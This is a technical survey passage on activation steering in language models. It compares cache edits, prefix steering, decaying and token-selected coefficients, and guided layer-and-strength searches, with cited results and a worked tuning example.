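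Editing a token's cached entries at one layer cannot change its entries at later layers, because the model has already computed them. This avoids the build-up from adding vectors to the residual stream at several layers. Some accumulation remains, because each new token attends to the edited entries at every layer and their effects combine in its own residual stream.

#### Results and failures

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 0.36 to 8 billion weights on four reasoning benchmarks. When the models always chose the most probable token, cache steering was more accurate than no steering in 20 of 24 comparisons and more accurate than activation steering in 19. It raised accuracy over no steering by an average of 1.3 percentage points, about as much as adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. It had a larger effect on the length of replies, which rose from an average of 156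 tokens to 297 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The comparison with activation steering doesn't isolate the benefit of a one-time edit. The activation vectors acted on every generated token at one layer, while the cache edit acted on one prompt token at all layers. A closer comparison would add a residual-stream vector to the last prompt token only.

Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as no steering, while activation steering took about 15. Any method that acts only during prefill should also avoid most of this slowdown.

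Accuracy was fairly stable as the coefficients changed. In Llama-3.2-1B, varying the key coefficient between 0 and 0.4 made little difference, and the best value coefficient was about 6. The keys also had little effect in the refusal experiment, although the range tested here was narrow.

One-time edits can still be too strong. In a test of reasoning styles on a 360-million-parameter model, 95% of replies steered toward numbered steps used the intended format, compared with only 35% of replies steered toward stating a strategy and then executing it. Every reply in the second group began with "Strategy:", and about half then repeated the word in a loop. The researchers had not tuned the coefficients for each style.

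### How an actual prompt acts on each token

Prompting also changes activations, so its effects can guide where to steer. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same reply through a model with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, then subtracted the activations token by token. The length of each difference vector shows how strongly the instruction changes the activations at that token.

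The instruction affected some tokens strongly and others barely. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effects were strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery. This makes sense because most words follow from the grammar and the words before them, whether or not the reply is flattering.

Some layers added almost nothing new to the effect except at the first few tokens of the question, and these alternated with layers that acted on many tokens. In the layers that acted on many tokens, the most affected tokens were largely the same. The accumulated effect grew in absolute length with depth.

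A constant coefficient ignores this pattern. To measure the mismatch, Heyman and Vandeputte divided the error in imitating the prompt by the size of the prompt's own effect:

$$E=\frac{\lVert\Delta_{\text{prompt}}-\Delta_{\text{steer}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{prompt}}\rVert}.$$

A perfect imitation gives $E=0$, and no steering gives $E=1$. For single-layer vectors, $E$ rose above 1 at the steered layer, so the activations there were less like the prompted ones than they would have been without steering. $E$ fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the model partly redistributes the effect of uniform steering to the appropriate tokens.

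That correction is not always enough. The researchers also steered models to follow formatting rules, such as avoiding commas, without stating the rule in the prompt. With a constant coefficient at one layer, Gemma-2-9B followed the rules 13.4% of the time, barely more than the 11.4% without steering. When a trained function set the coefficient for each token, the model followed them 66.1% of the time. The overall strength was fixed at 1 for both methods, so a larger constant coefficient might have done better.

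Using the same coefficient for every token can also work well. When the researchers trained vectors for all layers together to imitate trait instructions, constant and token-specific coefficients gave trait scores within one point of each other at a coherence of 80 in all three models. The case against a constant coefficient is therefore strongest when steering a single layer and for behaviours that depend on a few particular tokens.

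### Which option to start with

No experiment described here compares all these options on the same behaviour at equal coherence, so the defaults below are based partly on reasoning about how each option works.

| Situation | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long free-text replies | all generated tokens | keeps the cached question intact and acts throughout the reply |
| Answers of one token | last prompt token | the answer comes directly from this token, and steering only generated tokens would miss it |
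| Prompts that push against the behaviour | all tokens, with a small coefficient | full-sequence vectors resisted such prompts best |
| Many concepts, short prompts and enough compute for training | two template tokens at each end of the prompt | good overall scores without a coefficient search for each concept |
| Software that cannot run extra code during decoding | last prompt token or a cache edit | the intervention ends before the reply begins |

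Fonseca Rivera and Africa used the last prompt token in their detection experiments, where a single known site makes the intervention easy to trace. Steering all prompt tokens is useful for studying how a changed reading of the question affects the answer, but it is harder to recommend as a default because the output breaks down at a low coefficient.

A researcher who switches from steering generated tokens to steering the whole prompt should start the new sweep at no more than a tenth of the old coefficient. For steering all tokens, a thirtieth is safer, because the breaking points for generated tokens and all tokens differed by a factor of 17 in Gemma and 27 in Llama.

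## How long to keep steering during generation

Most steering code adds the vector at every generated token. For some behaviours, steering a single token at the start can be enough to change the whole reply. Other behaviours fade, or never appear, unless steering continues.

### How a short intervention can last

A vector added only at the last prompt token changes the first reply token directly. Its effect can then persist through the key-value cache and the words already written.

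In an example from Zhu and Zhu, a user asks how to synthesize an opioid. After one steered token, the model begins with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse without further steering. A model that has written "Sorry" is likely to refuse anyway, so the example doesn't show whether steering's effect on the cache also helps sustain the refusal. After the first few words, a researcher could recompute the cache without the steering vector and see whether the refusal continues.

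Steering only the first generation step doesn't always keep the model in the target language. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) asked Mistral 7B to name two types of desert biome and steered it towards Italian at the first step only. The answer began with "Due", the Italian for "two", but continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". When they steered at every step with a moderate coefficient, the answer continued in Italian.

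### Why one steered token can act like a prompt

Likewise, an instruction in the prompt influences the reply only through attention and the words that follow. Zhu and Zhu prove that steering one token can, under certain conditions, have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt.

Let $a_n$ be the weight the head gives to the last prompt token, before dividing by the total, and let $x_n$ be that token's value. Let $a_p$ and $x_p$ be the weight and value of the extra token. To replace both, the steered token needs

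$$a'=a_n+a_p,\qquad x'=\frac{a_nx_n+a_px_p}{a_n+a_p}.$$

If some direction in the residual stream changes how much attention the token receives without changing its value, the attention weight and the value can be adjusted separately. A single vector can then achieve both the desired weight and the desired value.

The proof covers one head and holds all other activations fixed. Each later token has its own query, and the match stays exact only if that query differs from the original in certain directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to grow when Zhu and Zhu steered more tokens or imitated a longer prompt. The proof motivates their behavioural experiments but doesn't predict the results, in part because those experiments use ordinary difference-of-means vectors, which are only partly aligned with the vectors from the proof.

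### Prefix Steering

Prefix Steering adds the vector at the last prompt token and stops there or, for longer prefixes, continues through the first generated tokens. A five-token prefix covers the last prompt token and the first four tokens of the reply.

Zhu and Zhu compared steering only a one- or five-token prefix with full steering, which starts at the same token and continues to the end, and with a written instruction. They used two sizes of Qwen3 (1.7 and 14 billion weights) and two of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion). They tested plain addition and COAST, a method that turns the activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the activation's length.

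They chose the layer and strength on 50 examples, testing nine depths from 10% to 90% of the way through the model and relative strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They kept the setting with the highest target score among those that retained at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability. Prefix and full steering used the same layer.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Capability test | Steering compared with a written instruction |
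|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | refuse harmful requests or answer harmlessly | MMLU-Pro | steering gave stronger control |
| Sentiment | reply positively to negative text | MMLU-Pro | the instruction worked well |
| Politeness | reply politely to impolite text | MMLU-Pro | the instruction worked well |
| Boxed answer | end with the answer in a LaTeX box | MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | the instruction worked well |
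| Plain answer | end with the answer in plain text | MATH-500 | steering gave stronger control |

Steering only a short prefix of the output often kept much of the behavioural effect of steering throughout, while preserving more capability. In the safety test on OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer made the model only modestly safer and reduced its capability more. Full steering gave stronger control in some of the other comparisons, so a short prefix is the better choice mainly when capability matters more than a few more points of control.

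The two formatting tasks are the best test of whether the effect lasts. Zhu and Zhu built the difference-of-means vector from the same problems with and without a formatting instruction. The steered model then solved a problem in up to 4,096 tokens, and a judge checked the format of the final line. Steering only a short prefix of the response still influenced that format, long after the steering had stopped.

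An opening word such as "Sorry" is unlikely to keep a model following a formatting rule through a page of algebra. The cached representation of the instruction probably matters more here, although early changes in how the model writes its reasoning could also contribute.

The comparison increased the steering strength tenfold at each step, so it tested nothing between 0.1 and 1, where difference-of-means vectors often worked best in other models. Full steering may therefore have been too weak at 0.1 and too strong at 1, and testing strengths in between could narrow the difference.

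The target behaviours are also easy to produce in chat models, which tend to be polite, positive and cautious without steering. Only the plain-answer task clearly requires changing a default, since the models seem to box their answers when unsteered. Zhu and Zhu did not test whether steering one token can make a polite model rude.

### Exchanging positions for strength

Steering fewer tokens weakens the intervention unless the coefficient rises. Zhu and Zhu's exchange rule for choosing the larger coefficient follows from the fact that an attention head computes an attention-weighted average of token values.

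If the code adds the vector with coefficient $\lambda$ at every token in a set $S$, the head's output changes by $\lambda\sum_{i\in S}a_i$ times the vector's contribution to a value. Here $a_i$ is the attention on token $i$ before steering. Steering only token $j$ with coefficient $\beta$ changes the output by $\beta a_j$ times the same contribution. The two changes are equal when

$$\beta=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i}{a_j}.$$

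Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, the steered tokens receive 0.10 of the attention in total, and the chosen token receives 0.04. Then $\beta=0.1\times0.10/0.04=0.25$. If the chosen token received only 0.01, $\beta$ would be 1. The required strength depends on how much attention the chosen token receives as well as how many tokens it replaces.

The rule is approximate because the vector also changes the keys, and therefore the attention weights. Let $s$ be the change in a token's attention score when the vector is added once, $D$ the largest distance between any two token values, and $V$ the length of the vector's contribution to a value. The difference between the two outputs is at most

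$$\frac{|s|}{4}\Bigl[D\bigl(|\lambda|+|\beta|\bigr)+V\bigl(\lambda^2+\beta^2\bigr)\Bigr].$$

If $s$ is zero, the outputs match exactly. Otherwise the bound grows with the square of the coefficient. In the example, $\lambda^2+\beta^2$ is about 0.07. If one token had to replace 128 equally attended ones, $\beta$ would be 12.8 and the sum about 164, so the guarantee is much weaker when one token replaces a long stretch of steering.

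Zhu and Zhu tested the rule on 100 safety prompts in OLMo 3 7B, comparing 128 tokens steered at a strength of 0.1 with one token steered at several strengths. The single-token strength predicted by the rule gave, on average, the attention output closest to that of the 128 steered tokens.

Matching that output doesn't guarantee the best behaviour, for several reasons:

- Each head and each later token distributes attention differently, so no single $\beta$ suits them all.
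- Full steering also changes each new token's own residual stream, which the rule leaves out.
- A perfect match would reproduce the harm that full steering does to capability, as well as its benefits.

A larger coefficient can compensate for steering only one token, but only up to a limit. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, the maximum usable coefficient was the same for steering the last prompt token alone as for steering all output tokens. Steering one token usually takes a larger coefficient to match the effect of steering many, so it probably can't match full steering that is already close to the maximum. This may be one reason why full steering sometimes controls behaviour more strongly.

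### Letting the coefficient decay

Instead of stopping abruptly, the coefficient can shrink as the reply grows. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used

$$\alpha_t=\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k,$$

where $t$ counts generation steps from zero, $\omega$ sets the rate of decay and $k$ its steepness. After each addition, the code restored the activation's original length. Zhu and Zhu tested linear decay, $\alpha_t=\alpha\max(1-t/K,0)$, which reaches zero after $K$ steps, and exponential decay, $\alpha_t=\alpha e^{-t/\tau}$, with $\tau=128$.

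These schedules differ greatly in how much they steer. The table shows the share of the starting coefficient that remains after a given number of steps. The last column sums the coefficients over 256 tokens and gives the total as an equivalent number of tokens steered at full strength. The linear schedule uses $K=256$ as an illustration.

| Schedule | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 16 | Step 64 | Total over 256 tokens |
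|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token prefix | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Five-token prefix | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Xie's formula, $\omega=0.5$, $k=3$ | 30% | 4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Xie's formula, $\omega=0.5$, $k=1$ | 67% | 33% | 11% | 3% | 10 |
| Exponential, $\tau=128$ | 99% | 97% | 88% | 61% | 111 |
| Linear, $K=256$ | 99.6% | 98% | 94% | 75% | 128.5 |

Xie steered Gemma 2 models with a single sparse-autoencoder feature, using decay, to make them solve mathematics problems step by step. With a large constant coefficient, the smaller model repeated "Since Since Since". Decay prevented this, and values of 3 or 4 for $k$ worked better than 1 or 2. The totals in the table show that these better settings apply about as much steering overall as steering only the first one or two tokens.

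Most of the gain seems to come from the first word. On a set of grade-school problems, decaying steering raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 22.3% to 49.1%. Adding the word "to" after the question, without steering, gave 48.7%. In the 2-billion-parameter model, steering raised accuracy from 5.8% to 16.8%, while adding "Since" gave 16.4%. In cases like this, the words already written can account for nearly all of the lasting effect, and a researcher could supply the word instead of steering.

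Xie kept the coefficient constant for formatting and language tasks, so these experiments don't show whether decay would work for them. Scalena and colleagues tested decay for languages, safety and formality. Linear decay preserved the effect on behaviour, with lower perplexity than a constant coefficient equal to its starting value. But linear decay adds only about half as much steering in total, so a smaller constant coefficient might have lowered perplexity somewhat too.

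Scalena and colleagues also use the model's predictions to set the coefficient. At each step, their method compares the probabilities of the likely next tokens with and without strong steering. The coefficient equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ, up to a maximum of 2. The method therefore steers only weakly when strong steering would barely change the prediction.

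The coefficient usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. When steering toward a language, it dropped once the reply contained a few complete words in that language. This is consistent with the finding that steering only "Due" failed. The method requires extra passes through the model at every step, so it saves no computation.

On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering only a short prefix with several alternatives: linear decay, exponential decay, this method, and another method that sets the coefficient with a probe. Some of the alternatives gave stronger control in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability. A fixed cutoff is therefore a reasonable first choice, and it adds only one setting to tune.

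### Spending a fixed budget of steered tokens

A reply may start well and drift later, when steering only a prefix or using a decaying coefficient can no longer correct it. Another approach is to steer only some tokens, spread over the whole reply.

The simplest way to steer only some tokens is to choose them at random. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token with a fixed probability. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens gave over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. For fear and sadness, steering about 70% of the tokens gave over 75% of the full effect. The best coefficient rose as the share of steered tokens fell, much as the exchange rule suggests.

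Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, chose the tokens more carefully. Their first method, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each activation already points towards the target behaviour. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the code steers token $t$ when

$$h_t\cdot u\le\theta.$$

The researchers set the threshold $\theta$ on separate data so that the code steers a chosen share of tokens.

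CFP looks only at the current token, so it treats a brief dip in the same way as a long drift. The second method, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also keeps a running average of recent shortfalls:

$$e_t=s^*-\hat s_t,\qquad \bar e_t=(1-\rho)\,\bar e_{t-1}+\rho\,e_t,$$

$$p_t=\mathrm{clip}\bigl(p_0+\kappa_pe_t+\kappa_i\bar e_t,\;0,\;1\bigr).$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the standardized value of $h_t\cdot u$, $s^*$ is its target, and $e_t$ is the shortfall. The code steers the token with probability $p_t$, which the clip function keeps between 0 and 1. The researchers adjusted $p_0$ to meet the budget and used $\kappa_p=1$, $\kappa_i=0.2$ and $\rho=0.2$, so the average covers roughly the last five tokens.

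Suppose $p_0$ is −0.2 and the current shortfall is 0.5. The probability of steering is 0.40 if the running average was also 0.5, and 0.24 if it was −0.5 because recent tokens were ahead of the target.

#### Effects on behaviour and fluency

The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with replies of up to 128 tokens in the main behavioural tests. At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS changed behaviour two to three times as much as selecting tokens at random or by the model's uncertainty. With about half of the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of full steering's effect on fear and sadness.

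The researchers measured the side effects by giving the steered models 200 general instructions. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. "Preferred" is how often a judge model preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one, with ties counting as half.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity, less toxicity | Preferred, less toxicity | Perplexity, more fear | Preferred, more fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | 23.0 | – |
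| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 48.6 | 38.4% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 33.1 | 40.7% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 27.1 | 46.9% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 25.4 | 44.6% |

The comparison with random selection is fair because both methods steered the same number of tokens with the same coefficient, so it shows that the choice of tokens affects both behaviour and fluency. The comparison with full steering is less fair, because steering half of the tokens at the same coefficient also halves the total intervention. Full steering with a smaller coefficient might have lost much less fluency.

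The running average adds less than the current measurement does. In a separate test on Gemma with half of the tokens steered, toxicity fell by 0.12 when the probability of steering was constant, by 0.21 when it depended only on the current token, and by 0.24 when it also used the running average. CFP is simpler and did about as well at larger budgets, so CLABS's extra settings are mainly worth tuning when the budget is small.

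Both methods add only one dot product per token and a few simple operations. Like the methods that set a separate coefficient for each token, they rely on the activation to show where the text has drifted. They also have to monitor the whole reply, so they don't suit software that can run extra code only while processing the prompt.

### Which tasks seem to need continued steering

In their random-steering experiments, Eshraghi and colleagues compared steering the opening of a reply with steering throughout. In one version, they steered the first 32 or 64 tokens of about 90% of Gemma-2-2B's replies. In another, they steered about 87% of all tokens at random.

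| Steering | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| First 32 tokens, in 90% of replies | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 tokens, in 90% of replies | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| About 87% of all tokens | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering the first 32 tokens gave most of the effect on toxicity, and steering another 32 added almost nothing. For fear, doubling the window nearly doubled the effect, but it was still only about half of what steering most tokens achieved. A non-toxic opening may lead to a non-toxic continuation, whereas a sentence expressing fear can easily be followed by a neutral one. The coefficient was the same throughout, so steering more strongly over a short window might have induced more fear.

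Together with the other experiments, this gives a rough guide to where to start.

| Task | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Refusal, or beginning step-by-step reasoning | one token, then five if the effect is too weak |
| Format of a final answer | one or five tokens, scoring only the final answer |
| Reducing toxicity | the first 32 tokens |
| Switching language | until the reply contains several complete words in the new language |
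| Sustaining an emotion | all tokens, or at least half of them chosen by CFP or CLABS |
| Unsafe or informal replies from a model that avoids them by default | all tokens, perhaps with a decaying coefficient |

The last row is based on Scalena and colleagues' finding that steering only the first step generally worked poorly, except for safe and formal replies, which the model already tended to give. Their method added vectors to the outputs of attention heads in every layer, so a residual-stream vector tuned for one token might do better.

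Steering remains largely untested on very long replies and tasks with several stages. The safety, sentiment and politeness replies in Zhu and Zhu's experiments were at most 512 tokens long. A single score for the whole reply can also miss an effect that fades halfway through, which scoring the last third separately would reveal. If the target score is much lower in the last third than at the start, the researcher should steer for longer before trying a larger coefficient.

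## Tuning layer, position and coefficient together

For a given choice of tokens, tuning means searching for a combination of layer and coefficient that steers the model well. Scoring one combination requires generating and judging a batch of replies, so a researcher has to find a good one from a few dozen measurements. Almost any search succeeds when a wide range of combinations works, but a coarse grid can miss a narrow range and make the behaviour look impossible to steer.

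### GRACE: a guided search

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* argues that missed peaks explain much of the apparent failure of steering with a single direction, which it calls rank-1 steering. The researchers tested 20 concepts, from sycophancy to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They call their workflow GRACE, for Granularity- and Representation-Aware Concept Engineering. The height of their surface, the utility, is

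$$U(\ell,\alpha)=\frac{\text{concept score}+\text{coherence}}{2}.$$

A judge model gives both scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers average them over 100 questions. Unlike a minimum coherence requirement, an average lets a high score offset a low one, so 80 and 80 count the same as 98 and 62. It can also favor settings that barely steer the model. For the concept "professional", the best setting was at layer 5 of 80 in Llama and layer 2 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, with utilities of about 93. Chat models tend to write formally anyway, so these settings may have scored highest because they changed little.

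#### Ranking layers by prompt-boundary alignment

For each concept, a language model writes five pairs of opposite instructions, and the researchers combine each pair with 100 questions. This gives 500 pairs of prompts. At every layer they record the activation at the last prompt token, subtract one activation in each pair from the other and rescale the difference to length 1. Prompt-boundary alignment is the average cosine between these $N=500$ differences:

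$$A(\ell)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\hat v_i\cdot\hat v_j=\frac{N\lVert\bar v\rVert^2-1}{N-1}.$$

Here $\hat v_i$ is a rescaled difference and $\bar v$ is the mean of all 500. Expanding the squared length of the sum gives the second form, which avoids computing 124,750 cosines. If $\bar v$ has a length of 0.7, the alignment is 0.49.

The alignment only ranks the layers. The steering vector itself comes from activations averaged over the reply, because such vectors steered better.

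The search then uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a standard optimizer. It divides the settings tried so far into a good group and the rest, then tries a setting that looks more like the good group than the rest. Each search had 50 trials and chose among nine coefficients from 0.5 to 4.5, and the researchers ran it with three random seeds. Llama's 80 layers give 720 possible settings, and keeping only the 15 best-aligned layers reduces that to 135.

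This restriction cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best utility changed by only 0.16 points on average. Llama improved most, needing 43% fewer trials and reaching a best utility 0.8 points higher. But someone running a search doesn't know the best utility in advance, so the restriction saves trials only with a stopping rule, such as ending after ten trials without improvement.

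On Gemma 3 27B, the optimizer needed about 15 trials to beat a grid of 39 settings. Some of that advantage probably came from the range of coefficients, since 8 of the 20 concepts did best at values above 3, the grid's maximum.

#### When the shortlist leaves out the best layer

The restriction noticeably hurt results for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate concept in Gemma 2 2B, alignment peaked in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25, which were not on the shortlist. The restricted search reached a utility of 46 to 48, compared with 53 to 59 for a search over every layer.

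Before any steering, the researchers also compute alignment from activations averaged over the reply and correlate the two layer profiles. A correlation below 0.2 is a warning sign, so they then search the top 15 layers from each profile, usually 20 to 25 layers in total. This reduced the failures from eight to four. The correlation was this low in 21 combinations, most of which would have lost little without the wider search, but the extra layers added few trials.

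### Why some concepts have narrow peaks

The researchers trace much of the remaining difficulty to concept granularity, which they define as

$$G(\ell)=\frac{\gamma(\ell)}{A(\ell)}$$

and average over layers. Here $\gamma$ is the average cosine between differences that share a question but come from different instruction pairs. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs of differences share a question, so $A$ almost entirely measures agreement across questions. If $\gamma$ is 0.60 and the average across questions is 0.50, granularity is 1.20. The instructions then agree fairly well on a direction for each question, but that direction turns from one question to the next. Granularity below 1 means that the wording of the instruction changes the direction more than the question does.

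A single vector can't align fully with all of these directions, which narrows the range of useful strengths. Suppose a reply shows the concept when the added vector's component along that question's direction is at least 1, and the text breaks down when the vector is longer than 2.2. If the vector has a cosine of 0.9 with every question's direction, any length from about 1.1 to 2.2 works. If the cosine is only 0.5 for some questions, they need a length of at least 2, so only lengths from 2 to 2.2 work for all questions.

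Across the 60 combinations, higher granularity correlated modestly with a lower best utility (−0.46) and a slower search (0.37 to 0.44, depending on the type of correlation). In Gemma 3 27B, references to media had the highest granularity, 1.18, but still reached a utility of 87.6, while apathy had a granularity of only 0.82 and reached 74.2. Granularity is therefore more useful for deciding how many trials to allow than for deciding whether to give up on a concept.

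The coefficient still needs a sweep. Bas and Novak report in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the gap between positive and negative activations did not predict steering quality. They conclude that practitioners cannot use such statistics to choose coefficients in advance.

### A procedure with a worked example

The example below uses invented numbers. A researcher wants a 32-layer chat model to admit uncertainty more often in free-text replies of up to 300 tokens. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for this behaviour (the target score) and for coherence. Without steering, the average target score is 12 and the average coherence score is 94.

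#### 1. Fix the tokens and the selection rule

The replies are long, so the researcher starts by steering every generated token and checks that the code doesn't steer the prompt. The researcher will choose the setting with the highest target score among those whose average coherence, minus one standard error, is at least 85. The researcher sets aside 50 prompts for a coarse sweep, 200 for refinement and 300 for the final test. None of these prompts overlap with the examples used to produce the vector.

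Other rules are possible as long as the researcher chooses one before seeing results. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) searches strength and layers together, on 132 scenarios, for the highest value of

$$0.5\,L(h)+0.5\,\Delta V(h),$$

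where $L$ is the logical quality of the output at setting $h$ and $\Delta V$ is the gain in alignment with the intended values over the unsteered model. Another 132 scenarios served for the final evaluation. Using the gain makes the score easier to interpret, but if the unsteered score is the same for every setting, it doesn't change which setting wins.

#### 2. Measure the norms

At each layer, the researcher records the median activation norm over generated tokens, which will receive the vector. In the example, it rises from 12 at layer 8 to 50 at layer 26. Norms can differ even more between models. At the layers that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steered, the typical norm was 8.2 in Llama-3.1-8B but more than 100 in Qwen2.5-7B.

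#### 3. Shortlist the layers

In the example, prompt-boundary alignment points to layers 12 to 17, so the researcher picks layers 12 and 16, adds 8 and 20 on either side, and includes 26 in case the behaviour depends on late layers.

These extra layers are a precaution against selector errors. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, the three layers with the highest discriminability index recovered a median of 97% of the best layer's gain on multiple-choice questions, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, however, they reached an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.96 for the best layer.

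Wu and colleagues selected layers on held-out concepts, and a depth of 0.8 worked best in all five of their Qwen3 models. That was the deepest layer in their search grid, so the best layer could be deeper. A late layer makes sense here because they scored the probabilities of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", and late layers tend to suit vectors that promote particular words.

#### 4. Sweep relative strength

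The coarse sweep tests five layers at four strengths on 50 prompts, which takes 1,000 replies. Each cell gives the target score and then coherence.

| Layer (norm) | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.2$ | $c=0.4$ | $c=0.8$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (12) | 14, 94 | 22, 92 | 41, 80 | 30, 35 | drop: coherence falls before the behaviour is strong |
| 12 (16) | 18, 94 | 34, 92 | 62, 84 | 45, 40 | keep: narrowly below the limit at 0.4 |
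| 16 (22) | 17, 94 | 31, 93 | 60, 88 | 66, 58 | keep: best result within the limit |
| 20 (31) | 14, 94 | 20, 93 | 38, 91 | 59, 72 | drop: would reach only about 45 at a coherence of 85 |
| 26 (50) | 12, 94 | 13, 94 | 17, 92 | 24, 80 | drop: little effect at any strength |

A sweep with the same raw coefficient at every layer would have made layer 12 look much better than layer 16, because a vector of length 6.4 has a relative strength of 0.4 at layer 12 but only 0.29 at layer 16.

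#### 5. Refine around the best region

The researcher now tests layers 12, 14 and 16 at closer strengths on the 200 refinement prompts.

| Layer | $c=0.3$ | $c=0.35$ | $c=0.4$ | $c=0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 49, 90 | 56, 87 | 61, 83 | 63, 77 |
| 14 | 51, 91 | 60, 89 | 67, 86 | 70, 81 |
| 16 | 46, 91 | 54, 90 | 60, 87 | 65, 84 |

Among settings with average coherence above the limit of 85, layer 14 with a coefficient of 0.4 has the highest target score. Its coherence averages 86, but if the scores have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error for 200 prompts is 1.4, and subtracting it gives 84.6, which is below the limit. Among the settings that still pass after this subtraction, two tie for the highest target score at 60, and the researcher chooses layer 14 at 0.35 because its coherence is higher. The neighbouring settings also do well, so a small mismatch in deployment should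 do little harm.

If the model samples its tokens, some differences between settings are only noise. *Topological Steering* (2026) first runs the unsteered model with many random seeds, then ignores gains that are small compared with the spread across seeds. It ranks settings by a statistic of the activations, but the same method would work for judged scores.

#### 6. Compare token positions at the same quality

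The researcher then tests two other choices of tokens at layer 14, with five strengths each, starting the sweep for all tokens at a strength of about 0.01. Interpolating to a coherence of 89 gives the following results.

| Tokens steered | Strength | Target score | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated tokens | 0.35 | 60 | 70% |
| Last prompt token and first four of the reply | 0.60 | 44 | 72% |
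| All tokens, including the prompt | 0.02 | 57 | 63% |

The unsteered accuracy is 72%. Steering the prompt as well gives about the same target score but lowers accuracy by nine points, so the researcher keeps steering only the generated tokens. The comparison is slightly biased toward this choice, because layer 14 was selected in a sweep that steered only generated tokens. If the scores had been closer, it would have been worth running a separate layer search for each alternative.

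#### 7. Confirm on new prompts

The researcher freezes the setting and runs it once on the 300 test prompts, along with the controls.

| Condition | Target score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12 | 94 |
| Chosen setting | 57 | 88 |
| Same setting, opposite sign | 5 | 90 |
| Five random vectors of equal length | 13 (range 11–16) | 91 |
| Written instruction, no steering | 71 | 93 |

The target score drops from 60 to 57, as one would expect after picking the best of several noisy results. The direction matters, since random vectors do almost nothing. But the written instruction works better, so steering makes sense here only if the researcher has a reason not to use an instruction.

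The whole procedure takes about 8,100 judged replies, not counting the unrelated questions. Testing every layer at nine strengths on 200 prompts would take 57,600 for one choice of tokens.

Capability also needs a held-out test. Raj chose coefficients that seemed to lower scores on three benchmarks by at most one percentage point, then tested them on new questions. Of the 24 settings that involved any steering, 23 still changed the behaviour as intended, but only 9 also stayed within the capability limit. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests. Raj's rule used the lower end of a confidence interval, so some of the failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than a real loss of capability. The settings chosen under the three-point limit lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on grade-school mathematics, which was not among the three benchmarks.

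### Rules fixed in advance: the occupational-role study

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues fixed their rule for choosing layers and strength before they saw the results. They tested strengths on separate calibration questions and kept only those with average coherence above a minimum. From these, they chose the strength that produced the most successful answers (coherent and fully in role). They repeated this for each sampling temperature.

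| Model | Temperature | Coherence floor | Chosen strength | Gain in successful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 90.8 | 0.3 | 16.3 points |
| | 0.5 | 90.7 | 0.3 | 19.1 points |
| | 1.0 | 88.7 | 0.3 | 22.8 points |
| | 1.5 | 79.7 | 0.1 | not significant |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 88.9 | 0.5 | 7.0 points |
| | 0.5 | 89.7 | 0.2 | not significant |
| | 1.0 | 84.6 | 0.2 | not significant |

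A steering strength tuned without random sampling can be too high once sampling is on. In Llama, the usable strength fell by more than half with sampling, and steering no longer had an effect.

The calibration used one strength for all six roles, although the gain from the role-specific part of the vector ranged from 3 to 50 points across roles. The evidence for the layers chosen in Qwen was weak. Their success rate was 6.1 points higher than that of the layers selected when building the vectors, but the confidence interval, −1.1 to 13.3, included zero.

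Because Llama's results were poor, the researchers checked whether the steering code worked at all. They built a vector for answering in French and injected it in the same way. At the best strength, 77% of Qwen's answers were in clean, coherent French. None of Llama's were, which suggests that the problem was not specific to roles.

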